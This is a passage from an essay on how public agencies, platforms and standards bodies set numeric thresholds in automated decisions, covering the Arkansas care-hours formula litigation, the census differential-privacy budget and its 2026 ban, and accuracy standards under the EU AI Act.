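In *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996), a federal appeals court held that the department should have consulted the public before requiring an eight-foot perimeter fence around dangerous animals. Federal regulations required dealers in exotic animals to keep them in structurally sound enclosures. The department interpreted this as requiring the eight-foot fence in an internal memo, and it penalised an Indiana dealer whose fence was six feet high. The court reasoned that nobody could derive eight feet,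 rather than seven and a half or nine, from a duty to contain animals securely, so the department had made a rule by choosing that number.

A classifier threshold looks much like the eight-foot fence requirement, because nobody can derive a match score of 0.8 from a duty to investigate crime fairly. If an agency automatically refuses a benefit to everyone who scores below 0.8, the threshold binds applicants as firmly as a published regulation would. The argument is weaker if officials use the score only to choose which files to read first, because they can still decide each case either way.

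How much public consultation the law requires also depends on the statute. Morgan Lewis (2019), a law firm, describes a Medicare case from that year in which the Supreme Court ruled seven to one that the agency running the programme must consult the public even on a "statement of policy" if the statement establishes or changes a substantive legal standard. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts general statements of policy, so another agency might be able to adopt a similar number without consulting the public.

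Danielle Citron, an American law professor, applied this reasoning to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers can change a policy when they translate it into code. In Colorado, they had built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Officials had not announced these rules or given the public a chance to comment on them. Citron argued that agencies should not automate policies that have not been through rule-making, and that systems should record the rules behind each decision.

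Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger extended the argument to software that agencies buy in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). Purchasing rules are meant to get the government a fair price from honest suppliers. They give officials little reason to ask how a product weighs false positives against false negatives, so a vendor's engineers may in effect make that choice. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to identify such choices and consult on them. They also want agencies to buy systems that let officials see and change the settings, because consulting on a threshold achieves little if officials can't change it.

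Requiring an agency to consult on every setting would be unworkable, because engineers may adjust hundreds of parameters each time they retrain a model and consulting on each would take years. The agency could instead consult on an error target, or on how to weigh false positives against false negatives, and let engineers adjust the threshold accordingly. It would then have to consult again only if it wanted to change the target or the weighting.

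### Arkansas cuts care hours by formula

The Arkansas Department of Human Services pays for carers who help people with physical disabilities to dress, wash and eat. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person received. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a nurse asked about 30 questions until 2013 and more than 280 after that. From January 2016 the nurse still asked the questions, but a formula used the answers to put each person into one of 23 groups, which determined their hours. The nurse could no longer change the hours. The boundaries between the groups worked as thresholds, because a slightly different answer could move someone into a group with fewer hours.

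Seven people sued in January 2017. They alleged that the formula had cut their care by an average of 43%, according to Justia's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours a week, the maximum under one of the earlier programmes, to about 32. The plaintiffs described harms that included going without food and lying in soiled clothing, according to Midpage (2017), a legal research service.

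The department had published notice of a proposal to combine two care programmes, but the plaintiffs argued that the notice didn't disclose the new formula. The department replied that it had substantially complied with the notice requirements and that the people affected knew about the change. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs because they were likely to win. In his final ruling in May 2018, the trial judge found that the notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, and he barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services explains on its website.

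The ruling didn't give decisions back to the nurses. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, argued that the department could return to the old method, but the federal agency that partly funds the programme refused to approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department brought back the formula under an emergency rule, which state law allows without public notice if there is an imminent peril to health, safety or welfare. The judge suspended that rule and held the department in contempt of court. The department then proposed a permanent rule, invited comments and held five public hearings. In October the judge let it use the formula again.

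By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting, and more than 2,800 people were overdue for their annual assessment. In January 2019 the department switched to a method that state legislators had approved the month before. Three months later, the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two, because it considered the emergency rule a proper way to adopt the formula.

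*Ledgerwood* supports Citron's argument that a formula can be a rule, but it also shows how little that argument guarantees. The department had to tell people about the formula and listen to them, but no court decided how many hours a disabled person needs, and the same formula became lawful within five months. The delay also harmed new applicants. Later claimants have asked for more than notice. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes the case of a Nebraska man who wants a court to order an objective assessment that satisfies state law and constitutional due process.

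### Error rates across a whole platform

Meta doesn't have to follow rule-making procedures because it isn't a government agency. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek proposes a different way to judge its choices. She argues that errors are inevitable at the scale of a large platform, so the useful questions are "what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of errors should be preferred". She thinks people are wrong to treat moderation as a series of individual free-speech cases.

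Her opening example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020. The filters blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospital staff and let through advertisements from scammers. Either mistake could make a persuasive news story, but neither shows whether the filters were set well. That depends on how often Facebook made each mistake and how much harm each did.

Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or about 1.1 million a day. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, it made 11,000 mistakes a day. To find them all, about 23,000 people would have to work eight hours a day, carefully reviewing every decision for ten minutes, and they would still miss every violation that Facebook left up. The Oversight Board's fastest procedure took 12 days to decide two cases.

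Douek also argues that looking at the whole system widens the choice of actions. A platform that weighs the size of the harm, not just whether a post breaks the rules, can label the post, slow its spread or limit sharing instead of only removing it or leaving it up. It can accept more errors for a mild action, such as attaching a link to health information, than for closing an account. Because the balancing questions have no single right answer, she thinks the public will accept the results only if platforms explain how they reached them.

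The oldest objection, which Douek herself describes, is that rights belong to individuals. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects "everyone", and American free-speech law firmly rejects the idea that some speakers should put up with being silenced for the common good. When a platform removes a journalist's lawful video, she gains nothing from learning that its error rate is only 1%. This strongly supports letting her appeal, but it is a weak argument against measuring error rates, because a platform can do both. Douek wants strong procedural protection for people who face serious penalties.

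A system with a low average error rate can also be unfair to some groups. Police face search, for example, had a low false positive rate overall but a much higher one for Black women. Anyone who judges a system by its error rates therefore has to choose which groups and languages to report separately.

Error rates, like the appeals test, usually measure moderation only against the platform's own policy. If annotators ignored why people post videos like the one from Al-Shifa, an audit of thousands of removals could find every removal correct. Individual cases can reveal faults in the policy that error rates don't show, so a regulator has reason to examine both.

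### How the census chose its privacy setting

The 2020 US census is probably the most thorough example of public consultation on such a number. Federal law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identify a person, but doesn't state how small the risk of identification must be. In earlier censuses, the Bureau swapped some households' records with those of similar households nearby. Its internal tests later showed that someone with commercial databases could identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census, about a sixth of the population, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

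The Bureau switched to differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published counts. A setting called epsilon (ε) controls how much noise is added. In the basic definition, adding or changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. If ε is 0, the results reveal nothing about anyone and are useless. Raising ε makes the counts more accurate but weakens the privacy guarantee.

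Suppose the Bureau publishes how many people on a street are Hispanic. A neighbour knows everyone's answer except one man's, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the man is Hispanic. If the Bureau adds the simplest kind of noise to the count, the average error is 1/ε, and the neighbour can become at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure of the man's answer.

| ε | Average error in the count | Most certain the neighbour can become |
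|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 people | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1 person | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 people | 88% |
| 5 | 0.2 people | 99.3% |

Each additional table about the same people reveals a little more about them, and in the basic method the ε values add up. The Bureau therefore calls the total a privacy-loss budget and divides it among the tables. Setting ε, like setting a threshold, means trading one harm against another. If ε is too low, officials draw voting districts from inaccurate counts, and if it is too high, strangers can work out personal details.

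The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau officials, was responsible for the choice. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) explained the scale publicly and recorded the committee's decisions about the first test. The Bureau then applied the new method to 2010 census data and published the results so that people could compare them with the figures they already had. It released the first set in October 2019, three more in 2020 and another in April 2021 (Census Bureau, 2021).

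Many data users complained that the errors were too large. The Census Bureau replied in *New DAS Phase*, a newsletter, that it had fixed the budget only for testing, not for the real data. That budget, the total ε, was 4.5 in the November 2020 test and 12.2 in the main version of the April 2021 test. In June 2021 the committee settled on 19.61 for the data used to draw voting districts. The Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* divides this into 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. Most of the increase since April went to population totals and to figures on race and ethnicity for areas larger than a single block. The acting director said the decisions struck "the best balance" between detailed statistics and privacy, News Center Maine reported.

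An ε of 17.14 is a very weak guarantee in theory, because the multiplier e^17.14 is about 28 million. But ε is a worst-case limit for all the tables about people combined, and the Bureau spread the privacy budget over many counts, so a real attacker may learn far less than the limit allows. The public could see the exact value of ε but could not tell from it alone how likely a stranger was to identify them.

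The consultation changed the result, though it may not have represented everyone equally. Planners, researchers and state officials could find an error in the test data for their own area and complain about it. The roughly 330 million people in the census had no comparable way to see what a higher ε would reveal about them. That may help explain why commenters mainly pressed for greater accuracy.

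### From a number to a ban

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy. A three-judge court declined to block it, and the state later dropped the case. States then used the noisy data to draw their voting districts. In 2025 America First Legal, a conservative law group, challenged the method again. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report, says that a court found the suit too late and that the group refiled it to challenge another technique. That dispute reached the Supreme Court, but the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* shows that it now concerns imputation, the Bureau's way of filling in data for people it couldn't reach. No court in these cases decided whether 19.61 was a lawful setting.

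On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) ended the argument about ε by banning random noise from all new statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The two agencies must instead publish less detail, for example by rounding or grouping people together, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping. Data the bureau has already published, including the 2020 census, stay as they are.

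*Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, points out that the order took effect immediately and without public comment. The law didn't require public comment. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) explains that such orders are internal directives, although data users at a public briefing thought a directive was an inadequate way to make so large a change. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users expects less privacy, less usable data or both. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not reply when asked for examples.

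The Secretary of Commerce, who signed the order, has a democratic claim to make this choice because he answers to an elected president, whereas the committee that chose 19.61 consisted of officials. The Data Foundation, a research group, separates the order's instruction about methods from its policy choice about acceptable risk. The order puts accurate information first and bans one method of protection, but it never states how much risk of identification is acceptable.

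If the Bureau can protect people only by grouping them, someone will still have to decide how many people a group must contain, as Medicare did when it set its minimum of 11. A minimum that is harmless in a city could remove most of the detail for a county of a few hundred people. The Bureau plans to publish test data in mid-2027 and ask for comments before it decides on its methods for the 2030 census, so the public may get another chance to argue about a number.

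### "Appropriate" accuracy under the AI Act

The European Union has given part of the work to private organisations. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", the phrase that Wei and colleagues used to interpret the Digital Services Act. The Act sets no minimum, but developers must state the level of accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and many used by the police.

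The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed standards for the Act. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and other organisations to write the technical text. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, a developer who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. Nobody has to use the standard, but developers who don't must show another way that they comply.

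The standards organisations missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties themselves. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

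Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected the standards bodies to do much of the real rule-making, although these bodies have little experience with fundamental rights and consumer groups struggle to influence them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the members it identified on the AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies.

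People may also have to pay to read a standard. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the ones at issue. A citizen who wants to argue about what counts as accurate now has a better claim to see the text.

There is a good case for letting engineers standardise how to measure accuracy. For example, a common rule for choosing test items would make the precision figures that platforms report under the Digital Services Act easier to compare. But technical knowledge gives engineers no special authority to decide how many errors are acceptable.

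A standard that covers everything from credit scores to medical devices can hardly set a single maximum error rate. It is more likely to require developers to choose suitable measures, set a level and justify it. The task of defining "appropriate" accuracy under the Act would then pass from parliament to the standards bodies and on to the developer, who would choose the number.

### Speed, expertise and gaming

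Companies and agencies give three main reasons for setting thresholds themselves. The first is speed. Abuse on Instagram rose within days of the attack on 7 October 2023, and a consultation would have taken too long to help. But the need for speed justifies only a temporary power. The Arkansas emergency rule shows how the law can let an agency act first and justify itself afterwards. Meta's lower thresholds were still in force two months after the attack, by which time the company could have published its reasons and asked for comments.

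Technical expertise is a better reason to let engineers make some choices than others. Engineers know how a classifier's errors change with the threshold, and outsiders usually don't. But engineers have no special knowledge of how badly a wrongful removal hurts a shopkeeper in Ramallah, or how much a few missing people matter to a small town. The census tests worked because they combined these two kinds of knowledge. The Bureau ran the algorithm and published the results, and local officials could see how the errors would affect the figures they used.

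Operators also argue that people will game a published threshold. This is a serious problem where someone can easily change an item and try again, but secrecy gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a spammer has 1,000 versions of an advertisement, ordered from mildest to most blatant, and the filter blocks everything beyond some point in the list. He can find the most blatant version that gets through in about 10 uploads, because each one halves the range he has to search. Limiting how often he can upload would do more to stop him than hiding the threshold.

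The argument for keeping thresholds secret is much weaker for other systems. A burglar who knows that the police use a face-match threshold of 0.80 can't adjust his face to score 0.79 on a doorbell camera. A loan applicant who learns the bank's cutoff may pay off a credit card to reach it, which is what a lender should want. Germans who trim a film clip to fit the 15-second limit are doing what the law allows.

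An operator whose users would game a published threshold can keep it secret and still disclose the error rates for each group and language, the weight it gives to each kind of error, and the dates of any changes. A regulator or court can see the threshold in confidence, as the Court of Justice required for credit bureaus that claim trade secrecy.

### Letting the people affected choose

In public consultations, people usually comment on a number that someone else has proposed. Few experiments let people set a classifier's threshold themselves, though some projects have come close.

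*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes an experiment with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. The researchers asked donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations how to decide where each delivery should go. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, weighing facts such as distance and local poverty. The researchers built a model of each person's choices and used the models to cast votes on every delivery. In a test on past data, the algorithm assigned more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making volunteers drive further. The participants chose how to rank recipients rather than a cutoff, but researchers could use the same method to ask people how many wrongful removals they would accept to prevent one threat.

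Wikipedia's volunteers have more direct control. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, offers a tool called Automoderator that scores each new edit and reverses those most likely to be vandalism. The editors of each language edition decide whether to use it and how cautious it should be, which in practice sets the threshold. Anyone can see which edits the tool has reversed.

Even there, the people who choose the threshold are not quite the same as the people it affects. Experienced editors, who spend hours removing vandalism, benefit most from a low threshold. Newcomers are more likely to have a good edit wrongly reversed, and those who give up as a result won't take part in the next discussion of the settings. The census had a similar imbalance between the people who used the data and the people described in it. An organisation that wants to choose more fairly could invite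 a random sample of those affected, show them the expected errors at several thresholds and pay them for their time.
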